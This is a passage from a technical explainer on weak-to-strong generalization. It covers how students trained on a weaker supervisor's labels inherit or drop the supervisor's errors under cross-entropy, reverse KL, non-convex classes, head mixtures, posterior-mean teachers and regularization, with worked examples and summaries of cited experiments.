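Standard training thus has a guarantee for standard classifiers, but the guarantee concerns KL(student‖target), which people rarely measure. The usual test loss can rise.

Take the one-weight student again, with the two inputs equally common. Suppose the target has w = ln 99, so the correct probabilities are 0.99 and 0.9999. The supervisor gives 0.75 and 0.375. Cross-entropy training then leads to w = 0, and the student outputs 0.5 for both inputs.

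| Error | Supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| KL(model‖target) | 2.839 | 2.758 |
| KL(target‖model) | 0.611 | 0.665 |

The misfit is 0.081, and the first error falls by exactly that amount. The second error, which equals the usual test loss up to a constant, rises. The target is realizable, the class is flat in log-odds, and training is perfect, so all of the theorem's conditions hold.

The guarantee is even less informative when the right answers are certain, as on most benchmarks. If the target gives "yes" a probability of exactly 1, then KL(student‖target) is infinite for any student that gives it a probability below 1. The target also isn't strictly realizable, because a logistic student never reaches a probability of 1.

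The choice of direction makes little difference to a student that starts near its supervisor and can closely match it. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) show in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* that the training gradients of the two losses agree to first order when the two models are close. The direction matters much only when the models disagree substantially and the student therefore has something to drop.

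### What cross-entropy training drops

How the loss responds to the student's raw scores determines which errors the student keeps. Under cross-entropy, raising the score for an answer changes the loss at a rate equal to the student's probability for that answer minus the supervisor's, as the derivation in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) shows. A logistic student computes its score by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. The loss therefore changes with each weight at a rate equal to the average of (student − supervisor) × feature. At the best fit all these rates are zero:

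E[(supervisor − student) · feature] = 0, for every feature

E stands for the average over inputs. If a realizable target takes the student's place in this equation and the equation still holds, the target is itself a best fit, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the weights and has no other kind of flat point. The reverse is also true: if the student has learned the target, the equation must hold for the target. So the student recovers the target exactly when

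E[(supervisor − target) · feature] = 0, for every feature

The equation means that the supervisor's errors in probability must be uncorrelated with everything the student can use. If the student has a constant feature, as most do, the errors must also average zero. Under squared loss, the same condition makes a student with the same features discard an error completely.

In the one-weight example, the supervisor's probabilities differ from the student's by +0.25 and −0.125. Multiplied by the features, 1 and 2, these differences become +0.25 and −0.25, which cancel, so w = 0 is the best fit. If the correct probability for both questions had been 0.5, the differences would have been the supervisor's errors, and the student would have removed them entirely. With the target near certainty, the same labels produce the same student, which is then badly wrong. As with squared loss, we can't tell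 from the labels which case we are in.

Under squared loss, the part of an error that the student inherits depends only on the error. Here it also depends on the target, so errors that the student can partly fit are harder to analyse. Raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the log-odds by 0.41, but raising it from 0.89 to 0.99 increases them by 2.5. The weights act on log-odds, so the same mistake in probability can require a much larger change in the weights when the target probability is near 0 or 1.

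If one yes-or-no label in five is flipped at random, a correct probability of 0.9 becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 on average, while 0.5 stays at 0.5. The error is largest where the correct probability is closest to 0 or 1, so it is correlated with the features that make the answer predictable. A cross-entropy student will copy much of this loss of confidence, even with unlimited labels. Its yes-or-no answers can still be mostly correct, because the flips move probabilities towards 0.5 but not past it. This is consistent with the high accuracy that Burns and colleagues found after random flips, but such a student's probabilities would be a poor guide to how often it is right.

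Xu and colleagues tested similar supervision by moving labels towards 50:50 without letting any cross it. Students trained with cross-entropy quickly lost accuracy as the labels got closer to 50:50. Students trained with reverse cross-entropy, which is KL(student‖supervisor) plus the student's own entropy, stayed accurate even when labels had moved 99.9% of the way. The entropy term penalises uncertain predictions, so it pushes the student towards confident ones even where the supervisor's labels are close to 50:50.

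Supervisor behaviour that a cross-entropy student cannot fit also makes the student less certain. For a student with a softmax output at its best fit, Zucchet and Linderman prove that

student's average entropy = supervisor's average entropy + misfit

This follows from the zero-correlation condition. The student's score is a weighted sum of its features, so if the disagreement is uncorrelated with every feature, it is also uncorrelated with the score. Replacing the supervisor's probabilities with the student's in the cross-entropy loss then leaves its value unchanged, so the loss equals the student's own entropy. The identity also gives another way to measure misfit, but it is no better than measuring misfit directly for identifying which supervisor errors the student has inherited.

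### Two labels and one constant

We can compare the two directions on the same labels using a simple student that must give two equally common inputs the same probability of "yes". The supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on the first input and 0.5 on the second. The student's class is convex in both probabilities and log-odds, so both guarantees apply.

Cross-entropy training on the supervisor's labels, 0.9 and 0.5, gives their ordinary mean, 0.70. Reverse-KL training averages their log-odds instead. These are 2.197 and 0, and their mean of 1.099 corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. Nielsen and Nock (2007), in *On the Centroids of Symmetrized Bregman Divergences*, prove the general rule. When the labels are the divergence's first argument, the best constant is their ordinary mean for any Bregman divergence. When the constant is the first argument, it is found by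 taking the slope at each label of the convex function that defines the divergence, averaging those slopes, and converting the average back to the labels' scale.

Each student is exactly right for a different target. If the target is 0.70, the supervisor's errors in probability are +0.2 and −0.2, which cancel in the ordinary mean. If the target is 0.75, the errors in log-odds are +1.099 and −1.099, which cancel, although the errors in probability, +0.15 and −0.25, do not.

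For a target of 0.6, neither student is right, but the identity for reverse-KL training still holds. The supervisor's error, KL(target‖supervisor), is 0.1657. The student's error is KL(0.6‖0.75) = 0.0541, and the misfit is 0.1116. These add up to the supervisor's error:

0.1657 = 0.0541 + 0.1116

Cross-entropy training has a matching identity with the order of the divergence's arguments swapped. KL(supervisor‖target) is 0.12335, the sum of KL(0.70‖0.6) = 0.02160 and a misfit of 0.10175.

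The next table gives the usual kind of error, KL(target‖model), for several targets.

| Target | Supervisor | Cross-entropy student (0.70) | Reverse-KL student (0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.1657 | 0.0226 | 0.0541 |
| 0.70 | 0.1180 | 0 | 0.0064 |
| 0.75 | 0.1116 | 0.0062 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.1186 | 0.0257 | 0.0070 |

The reverse-KL student improves on its supervisor by 0.1116 in every row, as its guarantee requires. But the guarantee doesn't ensure that the reverse-KL student will outperform the cross-entropy student. When the target is 0.60, the cross-entropy student has less than half the error of the reverse-KL student, even on the measure the guarantee uses.

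Reverse-KL training gives confident labels more influence than cross-entropy does. If the supervisor raises its first answer from 0.9 to 0.9999, the cross-entropy student moves from 0.70 to 0.75, while the reverse-KL student moves from 0.75 to 0.99. This helps if the supervisor is confident only when it is right. Yao and colleagues recommend reverse KL because weak supervisors' low-probability answers tend to be noisy, but they warn that it may amplify extreme noise and the supervisor's biases. A supervisor that is confidently wrong about one kind of input can greatly distort a reverse-KL student's predictions.

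The example also confirms the entropy identity. The supervisor's two labels have an average entropy of 0.509, and the cross-entropy student's entropy is 0.611. The difference of 0.102 equals the misfit. Reverse KL has no such identity. Zucchet and Linderman found in simulations that it usually makes a student more certain than its supervisor, but that the effect reverses when the task is too hard for the student. The student in the example is such a case because it has only one constant, and its entropy under reverse KL is 0.562, also above the supervisor's. In Zucchet and Linderman's experiments with large language models, reverse KL never raised the average entropy.

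### Tests on text and images

Mulgund and Pabbaraju first repeated the artificial experiments of Charikar and colleagues on classification tasks with 2, 10, 50 and 100 classes. They trained with reverse KL, and each student was a weighted average of 100 output layers, which brings the set of possible students closer to being convex in probabilities. Gain and misfit were nearly equal, though the match was noisier with 100 classes.

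They then used the smallest GPT-2 model as a supervisor for the three larger ones. The four datasets covered yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ), science questions (SciQ), everyday reasoning about stories (CosmosQA) and product reviews (Amazon Polarity). For each dataset, they fitted the supervisor's last layer on half of the training data, using the true labels, and then used the supervisor to label the other half. They trained only the students' output layers, with a penalty on large weights, and repeated each run from ten random starting points.

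Every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor. On all four datasets, larger students had lower test losses and predictions that differed more from the supervisor's. On three of the datasets, accuracy never fell as student size increased, although the theorem doesn't cover accuracy. The accuracies were lower than those of Burns and colleagues, who trained whole networks. Mulgund and Pabbaraju add that reverse KL is a non-convex function of the weights even for a single logistic layer, so training may not have reached the best fit.

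For images, the supervisor was AlexNet and the students were ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/8. On both CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,000, the student with the larger misfit again had lower test loss and higher accuracy. The transformer's accuracy on ImageNet was higher than the 64.2% that Burns and colleagues had reported for the same pair of models with cross-entropy training. The two set-ups differ in both the direction of the loss and the number of output layers, so it isn't clear which difference helped.

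These trends are weaker evidence for the theorem than they look, because only the student changed. A student with better features tends to be more accurate and also disagrees with the supervisor's mistakes, so misfit and gain would rise together even if the inequality were false.

The inequality itself did not hold on the real datasets, where the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of the difference to targets outside the student class. Even students trained on true labels had a substantial test loss, so the class couldn't represent the correct answers. As under squared loss, a target outside the class can add to the misfit without adding to the gain.

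To test this explanation, they replaced the target with the predictions of the best student trained on true labels, which lies inside the class by construction. When they measured the errors of supervisor and student against this new target, gain and misfit matched much more closely across the text and image datasets. This supports their explanation, but the gain in this test is progress towards the best available student, not towards the truth. The correction also requires true labels, so a developer who has only the supervisor's labels cannot tell by how much the misfit overstates the gain.

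Yao and colleagues compared the two directions under equal conditions, which Mulgund and Pabbaraju did not do. They used preference data about harmless and helpful chatbot replies, and in each run they trained one model from the GPT-2 family on 4,000 labels from another. Reverse KL produced a more accurate student than standard KL in all 12 combinations of dataset and models. Reverse cross-entropy matched or beat standard cross-entropy in 10 of the 12.

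Later results are less one-sided. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks on the same two kinds of preference data, with students as large as Qwen-14B. Reverse cross-entropy was better for all six pairs of models on helpfulness, by up to 1.4 percentage points. On harmlessness, standard cross-entropy was better for five of the six pairs, by up to 1.1 points. They also tried combining the losses, either by adding them together or by using the reverse loss only for labels the supervisor was unsure about. In all 12 cases, one of these combinations matched or beat both single losses.

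## Student classes that are not convex

Suppose there is one input and the student can give only two answers, 0 or 3. The correct answer is 0 and the supervisor's answer is 2. Training picks the answer closer to the supervisor's, which is 3, so the student's squared error is 9 while the supervisor's is 4. The target is realizable and training found the closest member of the class, so convexity is the only condition of Charikar and colleagues' theorem that fails. With a misfit of 1, the theorem would have capped the student's error at 4 − 1 = 3. The proof relies on a small step from the student towards the target, which is impossible here because the class contains nothing between 3 and 0.

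If the student class contains the target, the student's error is still bounded. Training minimizes distance to the supervisor over the class, so the student is at least as close to the supervisor as the target is. By the triangle inequality, the student is then at most twice as far from the target as the supervisor is, and its squared error is at most four times the supervisor's.

If a student class is closed (it includes its boundary) but not convex, some supervisor has at least two closest members in the class under squared loss. This follows from Bunt's 1932 proof that a closed set in Euclidean space must be convex if every point has exactly one closest member in the set. *Bregman distances and Chebyshev sets* (Bauschke, Wang and colleagues, 2007) extends the result to Bregman divergences. For the class {0, 3}, the supervisor at 1.5 is equally close to both members. If one of them is the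 target and training picks the other, the misfit equals the supervisor's error, and the bound for convex classes would wrongly require the student to have no error. Near such a tie, a tiny change in the labels can greatly change the student's error. If the target is 0, a supervisor at 1.49 produces a perfect student, and one at 1.51 produces a student with an error of 9.

### Networks and their output layers

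A network with one hidden ReLU neuron computes a function that is flat on one side of a kink and sloped on the other. It can learn max(0, x) or max(0, −x), but not their average, |x|/2, which slopes on both sides and needs two neurons, so the class of functions it can learn is not convex. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, prove that the same is true of every fixed architecture with at least one hidden layer, unless its activation function is a polynomial, which the usual ones are not. They show that a convex class could contain at most as many linearly independent functions as the network has weights and biases, but shifting a non-polynomial activation function left and right gives infinitely many.

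The gaps in the class can also be large. Petersen and colleagues show that, for ReLU and several other standard activations, you can pick any distance and some blend of networks will be further than that from every network of the same size, because multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes every gap ten times as wide. Some supervisors have no closest network. For example, a network with a smooth activation can get ever closer to a sudden step without reaching it, while its weights grow without limit.

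A non-convex class is different from a loss that is non-convex in the weights, which is the better-known property of neural networks. A student that computes a·b·x, with weights a and b, has a non-convex loss, but the functions it can learn are all the straight lines through the origin, which form a convex class. An ordinary classification layer has a cross-entropy loss that is convex in its weights, but the set of probability functions it can produce is not convex.

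Under reverse-KL training, this can make such a layer worse than its supervisor. The one-weight student from before, which answers "yes" with log-odds w for the first input and 2w for the second, is an example. The correct probabilities of "yes" are 0.99 and 0.9999, and the supervisor gives 0.692 and 0.4. The best fit is w = 0, so the student gives 0.5 for both inputs, and its usual test loss is higher than the supervisor's.

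| Model | First input | Second input | KL(target‖model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.692 | 0.400 | 0.618 |
| Student with one output layer | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.665 |
| Student with a mixture of layers | 0.583 | 0.497 | 0.592 |

### Mixing several output layers

Mulgund and Pabbaraju's repair is to average the probabilities from several output layers, or heads. The last row of the table shows its effect. In the example, the best mixture gives 59% of the weight to a head with w = −0.88 and 41% to a head that is almost certain of "yes". The student now beats its supervisor by 0.025, slightly more than its misfit of 0.023.

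The set of all such mixtures is convex, so the generalised Pythagorean inequality applies to it. For yes-or-no questions, one more head than there are inputs is enough to reach every mixture, but that is far too many to train on a real dataset. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore prove a version for k heads. With c possible answers, it says that

KL(target‖student) ≤ KL(target‖supervisor) − KL(student‖supervisor) + O(√(c/k))

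The target must be realizable by a single head, training must get close to the best mixture of k heads, and no head may give probabilities too close to zero. A penalty on large weights can enforce the last condition.

The proof uses random sampling. The best mixture might combine a million heads. If we treat its weights as probabilities, draw k heads at random and average them equally, the expected result is the original mixture, and the expected loss exceeds the original's by at most a constant times c/k. At least one draw must have a loss no higher than the average, so some mixture of k heads comes within that amount of the lowest possible loss. By the Pythagorean inequality, the divergence between a k-head student with a loss this low and the best mixture is of order c/k. A small divergence can change the test loss by as much as its square root, so the final error term is of order √(c/k).

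In the proof, this error term is roughly ρ^(3/2) × √(c/4k), where ρ is large if the heads' probabilities can get close to zero. If the heads can go as low as 0.01 for either answer on any input, ρ is 100. With two answers (c = 2) and 100 heads (k = 100), the error term is then about 71, while a student that always answers 50:50 has a test loss of only 0.69. Mulgund and Pabbaraju suspect from numerical calculations that ρ could replace ρ^(3/2), but the error term would still be about 7. The theorem is therefore evidence that more heads help, but it can't be used to work out how many are enough.

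Mulgund and Pabbaraju trained their largest students, GPT-2 XL for text and ViT-B/8 for images, with 1, 10, 50 and 100 heads. On the four text datasets and CIFAR-10, the difference between misfit and gain shrank steadily as heads were added, with little further improvement at the higher numbers. Some difference remained, which would be expected if the targets lie outside the student class, because adding heads does not correct for that. The trend did not appear on ImageNet. They suspect this is because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, ten times the largest number of heads.

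The drawback of making a class convex is that the student can then copy more of the supervisor's errors. Suppose the student that could answer only 0 or 3 may also give any answer in between. When the supervisor answers 2, the student now answers 2 instead of 3. This reduces its error from 3 to 2 if the correct answer is 0, but raises it from 0 to 1 if the correct answer is 3.

### Averaging over possible supervisors

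Xu and colleagues leave the student class as it is and replace the projection with a probabilistic argument. Training a supervisor involves randomness, such as which examples it sees and which weights it starts from, so the same procedure could have produced many different supervisors. For a given trained student, Xu and colleagues average the predictions of every supervisor that could have led to it, weighting each supervisor by its probability given that student. They call this average the "posterior mean" teacher.

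For example, suppose the student can again answer only 0 or 3, the correct answer is 0, and the supervisor is equally likely to answer 2 or 4. The student answers 3 in both cases, so 2 and 4 remain equally likely once we see its answer. The posterior mean of the supervisor's answer is therefore (2 + 4)/2 = 3, the same as the student's answer. The supervisor's average squared error is (4 + 16)/2 = 10, the student's is 9, and the misfit is 1. The gain is 10 − 9 = 1, so it equals the misfit even though the class is not convex.

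This works because the average squared distance from any fixed point to a group of supervisors is the squared distance to their mean plus their variance. This average is 9 + 1 for the target and 0 + 1 for the student. Subtracting the second from the first removes the variance and leaves the student's error, 9. The argument doesn't require moving between points in the student class, so the shape of the class doesn't matter.

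In general, the student differs from the posterior mean, which adds an error term. Let f be the target, s the student and g the supervisor, and let stars mark the slopes used in the three-point identity, which are log-odds in the case of KL for yes-or-no questions. E now averages over inputs and over all the possible pairs of supervisor and student. The theorem has one inequality for each direction of the divergence:

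E D(f, s) ≤ E D(f, g) − E D(s, g) + ε₁, where ε₁ = √(E‖f − s‖²) × √(E‖s\* − E[g\*|s]‖²)

E D(s, f) ≤ E D(g, f) − E D(g, s) + ε₂, where ε₂ = √(E‖f\* − s\*‖²) × √(E‖s − E[g|s]‖²)

E[g|s] is the posterior mean. As with convex classes, the first inequality applies to reverse-KL training and the second to cross-entropy training. The posterior mean averages the supervisors' log-odds in the first and their probabilities in the second. In both, the error term is the distance from the student to the target times the distance from the student to the posterior mean.

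Under squared loss, both inequalities become the same one, with an error term of

ε = 2 × √(student's error) × √(student's mean squared distance from the posterior mean)

Suppose the supervisor answers 2 and could not have turned out differently. The posterior mean is then the supervisor itself. The student at 3 is 3 away from the target and 1 away from the supervisor, so ε is 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. The bound is 4 − 1 + 6 = 9, which equals the student's error. The inequality is correct, but for a single fixed supervisor it is a rearranged triangle inequality, which holds for any three points, even if the student was never trained. Whether training has achieved anything therefore depends entirely on the size of ε.

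### A case where the error term vanishes

Xu and colleagues give one example in which they can prove that ε goes to zero. The supervisor is a linear function of d inputs. Its weights are random, each with variance B, and the inputs are scaled so that this randomness contributes B to the average square of the supervisor's output. The student has a layer of random, fixed features and fits the supervisor's labels by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. There are n labels, and n/d approaches a fraction γ₂ below 1, so the student has fewer labels than the supervisor has weights. As the student's number of features grows much faster than d,

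misfit → B(1 − γ₂)

For example, with d = 1,000 and n = 600, the labels determine the supervisor's weights in only 600 of 1,000 directions. The very wide student matches the supervisor in those 600 and learns a weight of zero in the other 400. The misfit is the variance in those 400 directions, 0.4B. The labels give no information about the supervisor there, so the best guess is its average weight. The example assumes that the average weights are small enough that zero is the best guess in the limit. The student therefore approaches the posterior mean, ε vanishes, and the gain is also 0.4B.

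The assumption about average weights keeps the squared length of the vector of average weights below a fixed limit as d grows, so the average supervisor approaches a function that outputs zero for every input. Each supervisor is then almost entirely noise, unrelated to the target. If B is 1 and the target's average square is also 1, the supervisor's error is 2 and the student's is 1.6, both worse than the error of 1 from a model that always outputs zero. The student's improvement over the supervisor would be larger with fewer labels, because the student would copy less of the noise.

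For supervisors that are right on average, the result can reverse. Suppose the average weights are the target's own weights, and let M be the target's average square. The student still copies the noise in 60% of directions, but it sets the weights in the other 40% to zero, which removes the target's weights along with the noise. Its error is 0.6B + 0.4M and the supervisor's is B, so the student improves on the supervisor only if the noise is larger than the signal (B > M). With B = 1 and M = 4, the student's error is 2.2, more than double the supervisor's. The student is no longer close to the posterior mean, because zero is a poor guess for the missing weights.

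### Experiments with ensembles and losses

A developer cannot compute the posterior mean, so Xu and colleagues approximated it by averaging several supervisors. They fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model on separate parts of a dataset, averaged the copies' log-probabilities, and trained students on the result. For Amazon product reviews, they used five parts of 10,000 reviews, half for training the supervisors and half for the students, and repeated the experiment with four random seeds. GPT-2 supervised its three larger versions, and Qwen-1.8B supervised Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B. They ran a similar test on sentiment in tweets, with three parts of 14,000 tweets.

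Students of the averaged supervisors had lower test losses than students of single supervisors. This only weakly supports the theory, because averaging usually improves a supervisor, and almost any account of training would predict that a better supervisor produces a better student.

Xu and colleagues also split the students' test loss into variance, which comes from differences between training runs, and bias, which is the loss of the average student. Averaging the supervisors mainly reduced the variance, but the bias, which averaging over runs does not remove, was much larger.

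The theory also led them to study the loss function. Both inequalities, written in terms of cross-entropy, contain the student's entropy as an extra term on the right, which suggests that confident students should do better. For a yes-or-no question, the slope of reverse cross-entropy with respect to the student's probability of "yes" is minus the supervisor's log-odds, whatever that probability is. The loss therefore keeps pushing the student towards certainty in whichever answer the supervisor favours.

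This explains why reverse cross-entropy stayed accurate in their label-smoothing test, even on labels very close to 50:50. They replaced each label Y with ½ + α(Y − ½), with α as low as 0.001, which turns 0.9 into 0.5004. The supervisor's more likely answer stays the same, so the direction of the push doesn't change. Reverse KL was much less robust than reverse cross-entropy in this test, although the two losses differ only by the student's entropy. The test lowers the supervisor's confidence without adding wrong answers, so it doesn't show that reverse cross-entropy is better at correcting mistakes.

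Xu and colleagues also prove that smoothing does not change the best student under reverse cross-entropy, but they treat the original labels as nearly certain. If the labels vary in confidence, smoothing can change the best student. Suppose a student must give the same answer to three equally common inputs, which the supervisor labels 0.99, 0.1 and 0.1. The log-odds are 4.6, −2.2 and −2.2, which add up to slightly more than zero, so the best student answers "yes". Heavy smoothing makes the log-odds proportional to 0.49, −0.4 and −0.4, which add up to less than zero, so the best student answers "no".

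The next table compares the two plain losses with the two ways of combining them, one that switches between them according to the supervisor's confidence and one that adds them. It gives percentage accuracies for Qwen-14B, the largest text student, supervised by Qwen-1.8B, and for two image models supervised by AlexNet.

| Task | Student | Standard | Reverse | Switching by confidence | Weighted sum |
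|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies | Qwen-14B | 96.03 | 94.93 | 96.08 | 95.70 |
| Helpful replies | Qwen-14B | 66.03 | 67.45 | 69.20 | 68.65 |
| Amazon reviews | Qwen-14B | 95.90 | 96.30 | 96.70 | 96.50 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 61.70 | 44.67 | 61.70 | 61.72 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/8 | 66.68 | 54.63 | 70.03 | 68.42 |

On ImageNet, reverse cross-entropy alone lowered the students' scores by 12 to 17 percentage points. The combined losses avoided this drop, and for ViT-B/8 switching by confidence added more than three points to standard training. Across the six pairs of models tested on helpful replies, the better combined loss beat standard cross-entropy by 0.3 to 3.2 points. On harmless replies, the advantage was 0.05 to 0.9 points.

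The smaller differences may not be real. Xu and colleagues report the best of four or five settings for each combined loss, while the two plain losses had no such settings. The Amazon reviews test set has 1,000 examples, so chance alone moves an accuracy of 96% by about 0.6 points. The gains of around three points are more convincing, but they only show that a loss function is useful. They don't test the theorem, because none of these experiments measured how far a student was from its posterior mean.

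### Errors that all the possible supervisors share

The theorem of Xu and colleagues guarantees an improvement on average over supervisors, but the student can still do worse than the particular supervisor a developer has. When the supervisor was equally likely to answer 2 or 4, the student's error of 9 was lower than the supervisor's average error of 10. But if the developer's supervisor happened to answer 2, its error was only 4, and the student's was still 9.

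Most of the error in that example remained, even on average. The two supervisors differ from their mean by 1 in opposite directions, and the student removes this variation. But their mean is 3 away from the target, and the student inherits all of that error. More generally, a student that matches the posterior mean has the same error as the posterior mean. If every supervisor the procedure could have produced overrates long answers, their average does too, and so will the student.

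In a plain-language summary, Xu and colleagues say that a student should learn from "the common signal behind weak supervision". That signal includes any mistakes the supervisors share. In their ensemble experiments, all the supervisors of a given student started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same kind of labels, so averaging would not remove errors due to either. Human raters who share a training manual or a blind spot would have the same problem.

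The theorem no longer needs convexity, realizability or sequential consistency, and the student no longer has to be the closest member of its class. In their place, the student has to be close to the posterior mean. This is harder to check than how well training minimised the loss. Under squared loss,

student's mean squared distance from the posterior mean = misfit − variance of the supervisor given the student

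A developer can measure misfit, but the variance depends on which other supervisors could have led to the same student. Normally there is only one supervisor and one student. Retraining both many times would show how much supervisors vary overall, but each run would produce a slightly different student, so estimating the variance for one student would require further assumptions.

The error term also contains the student's true error, which is unknown without correct labels. The larger that error is, the closer the student must be to the posterior mean for the bound to guarantee any gain. With a misfit of 1, the squared distance must be below 1/36 if the student's error is 9, and below 1/400 if the error is 100.

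## Regularised students, limited data and growing capacity

A student trained to the best fit in a linear class either copies each part of an error in full or drops it entirely. If developers penalise large weights, stop training early or have too few labels, the student learns only a fraction of each part of the error and a fraction of the target.

### Keeping a fraction of each direction

We can write any function as a sum of perpendicular directions, like the shift, tilt and bend on three inputs. Scale each direction so that its mean square is 1. In direction i, let fᵢ be the target's coefficient and eᵢ the supervisor's error, so that the labels contain fᵢ + eᵢ. If the student learns a fraction tᵢ of that, it ends up wrong by tᵢ(fᵢ + eᵢ) − fᵢ. Rearranging, squaring and adding over the directions gives

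student's error = Σ (tᵢeᵢ − (1 − tᵢ)fᵢ)²

A projection is the special case in which every tᵢ is 0 or 1. When tᵢ is between 0 and 1, the supervisor's error and the student's shrinkage can cancel, so the student can do better with a flawed supervisor than with a perfect one. Suppose f = 1, e = 0.5 and t = 2/3 in some direction. The label is 1.5, and the student learns two thirds of it, which is 1, the correct value. With correct labels, the same student would have learned 2/3 and had a squared error of 1/9.

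The cancellation depends on the sign of the error. If e = −0.5, the label is 0.5 and the student learns 1/3. Its squared error is 4/9, larger than the supervisor's 1/4. Li and Cai prove that this interaction between error and target disappears for all targets and errors only if the learner is a perpendicular projection.

Choosing t to cancel the error exactly requires knowing the error. Suppose instead that we know only that the errors in a direction average zero and have a mean square of v. The interaction then averages out, and the expected error is t²v + (1 − t)²f², which is lowest at t = f²/(f² + v). With f = 1 and v = 0.25, the best fraction is 0.8, which lowers the error only from 0.25 to 0.20. Where the target's coefficient is zero, the best fraction is also zero, which removes the error entirely. Shrinkage therefore helps most when the supervisor's errors lie in directions where the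 target's coefficient is close to zero.

Common training methods set all the fractions through a single number. Let ψᵢ be the variance across inputs of the student's feature in direction i. With unlimited labels, ridge regression with penalty λ gives tᵢ = ψᵢ/(ψᵢ + λ). Gradient descent that starts from zero and stops at time T gives tᵢ = 1 − e^(−ψᵢT).

| Training | Fraction kept when ψ = 1 | Fraction kept when ψ = 0.01 |
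|---|---|---|
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Stopped at T = 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Stopped at T = 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both methods keep more of the high-variance directions than of the low-variance ones. Neither can keep one direction and drop another with the same variance, so they remove errors well only if the target lies mainly in high-variance directions and the errors mainly in low-variance ones. The name *weak-to-strong* can be misleading here. In one theorem of *What Makes a Strong Model?*, the student beats its supervisor because it trains for fewer steps and so never learns the supervisor's noise in the low-variance directions.

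A supervisor trained with too small a ridge penalty fits noise in its training labels. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves that a suitable penalty on the student can compensate for this. It also shows that when penalties can differ between directions, a student whose penalties fit the target better can outperform its supervisor.

A pretrained student starts with a coefficient aᵢ in direction i instead of zero. Early stopping then pulls it towards aᵢ, and the second term in the formula becomes (1 − tᵢ)(fᵢ − aᵢ). The closer the student is to the target before it sees any labels, the less error early stopping adds.

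### How capacity changes copying

Suppose the target is (3, 1, 0, 0) and the supervisor's error is (0, 0.5, 1, 1). The labels are then (3, 1.5, 1, 1), and the supervisor's squared error, summed over the coordinates, is 2.25. Four students of increasing size can use the first one, two, three and four coordinates respectively.

| Coordinates used | Student learns | Student's error | Gain | Misfit |
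|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.25 | 4.25 |
| 2 | (3, 1.5, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | (3, 1.5, 1, 0) | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | (3, 1.5, 1, 1) | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |

The smallest student misses part of the target. The second can represent all of the target and little of the error. Each further coordinate adds only errors, and the largest student imitates its supervisor perfectly. Misfit falls steadily as the students grow, so it doesn't show which size is best. A developer who picked the student with the largest misfit would get four times the error of the best student.

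The ridge example of Xu and colleagues favours large students, which seems to contradict this result, but widening the student has a different effect there. A shortage of labels stops the student from copying the whole supervisor, and widening the student only removes the randomness that comes from its own features. In the table, a larger student copies more of the supervisor.

Size also has a limited role in the theory of random-feature networks with a ridge penalty. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows when a student's error falls at a faster rate than its supervisor's as data and models grow. If variance dominates the supervisor's error, a well-chosen student can always achieve a faster rate. If bias dominates, the student must be wider than its supervisor to do so.

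In practice, a larger pretrained model also has different features, and may need fewer of them for a given task. That could explain why the larger student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments agreed less often with their supervisors' errors.

### Supervisors and students with different features

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, work out how much error passes from a supervisor to a student that uses different features. They give the example of identifying a car's make from a photograph. One model can do this well using the logo, which is simple, and another using the shape of the body, which is complicated. If the supervisor uses body shape and learns from a small set of noisy labels, it will make mistakes about body shapes. These mistakes have almost nothing to do with logos, so they act as random noise for a student that uses logos, and average out over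 many examples.

In their model, the supervisor fits n noisy true labels and then labels N new inputs for the student. Neither model uses a ridge penalty. The supervisor's features span W directions and the student's span S. The overlap V is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions. It is zero if they are perpendicular, and W if the student has all of the supervisor's directions. For Gaussian features, the student inherits this share of the supervisor's variance:

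(V + (S/N)(W − V)) / W

Inside the overlap, the student copies all of the supervisor's noise, and more labels do not reduce it. Outside the overlap, the student absorbs only about S/N of the noise, because it fits S weights to N noisy labels.

Dong and colleagues tested this on artificial data with W = 200 and S = 100, and the measured errors matched the theory. With an overlap of 10 and 1,000 labels from the supervisor, the formula predicts that the student inherits 29/200, or 14.5%, of the variance. With an overlap of 90, it inherits 50.5%. Unlimited labels would lower these figures to 5% and 45%.

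They also compared the student with a copy of itself trained directly on the n true labels. With the small overlap, learning from the supervisor was better when n was moderate and N was large, but direct training eventually became better as n grew. With the large overlap, the student beat its supervisor but not the directly trained copy. A developer who still has the supervisor's training labels may therefore get better results by training the student on them directly.

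Dong and colleagues trained models to estimate people's ages from 20,000 photographs of faces. The student was CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, and the supervisors were five image classifiers from the ResNet family. They trained only the last layers. Here too, supervisors whose features differed more from the student's gave better results.

The formula covers only the noise that the supervisor picked up from its training labels. Dong and colleagues prove that the student's bias is at most the supervisor's bias plus a term for the student's own limitations, which doesn't guarantee any improvement. When they lowered the label noise to about the size of the errors due to the two models' features, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor.

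### Predicting the inherited error from the features

Errors due to a supervisor's limited features are the subject of Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They write P_w for the operation that turns true labels into the supervisor's predictions. If the true labels are y, the supervisor misses (I − P_w)y, where I leaves y unchanged. The student's operation Pₛ then picks out the part of this that the student can learn. Both operations shrink each direction by a ridge-like fraction. Let the gap be the mean squared difference between the student and a copy of it trained on true labels. As the number of labels grows,

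gap ≈ mean square of Pₛ(I − P_w)y

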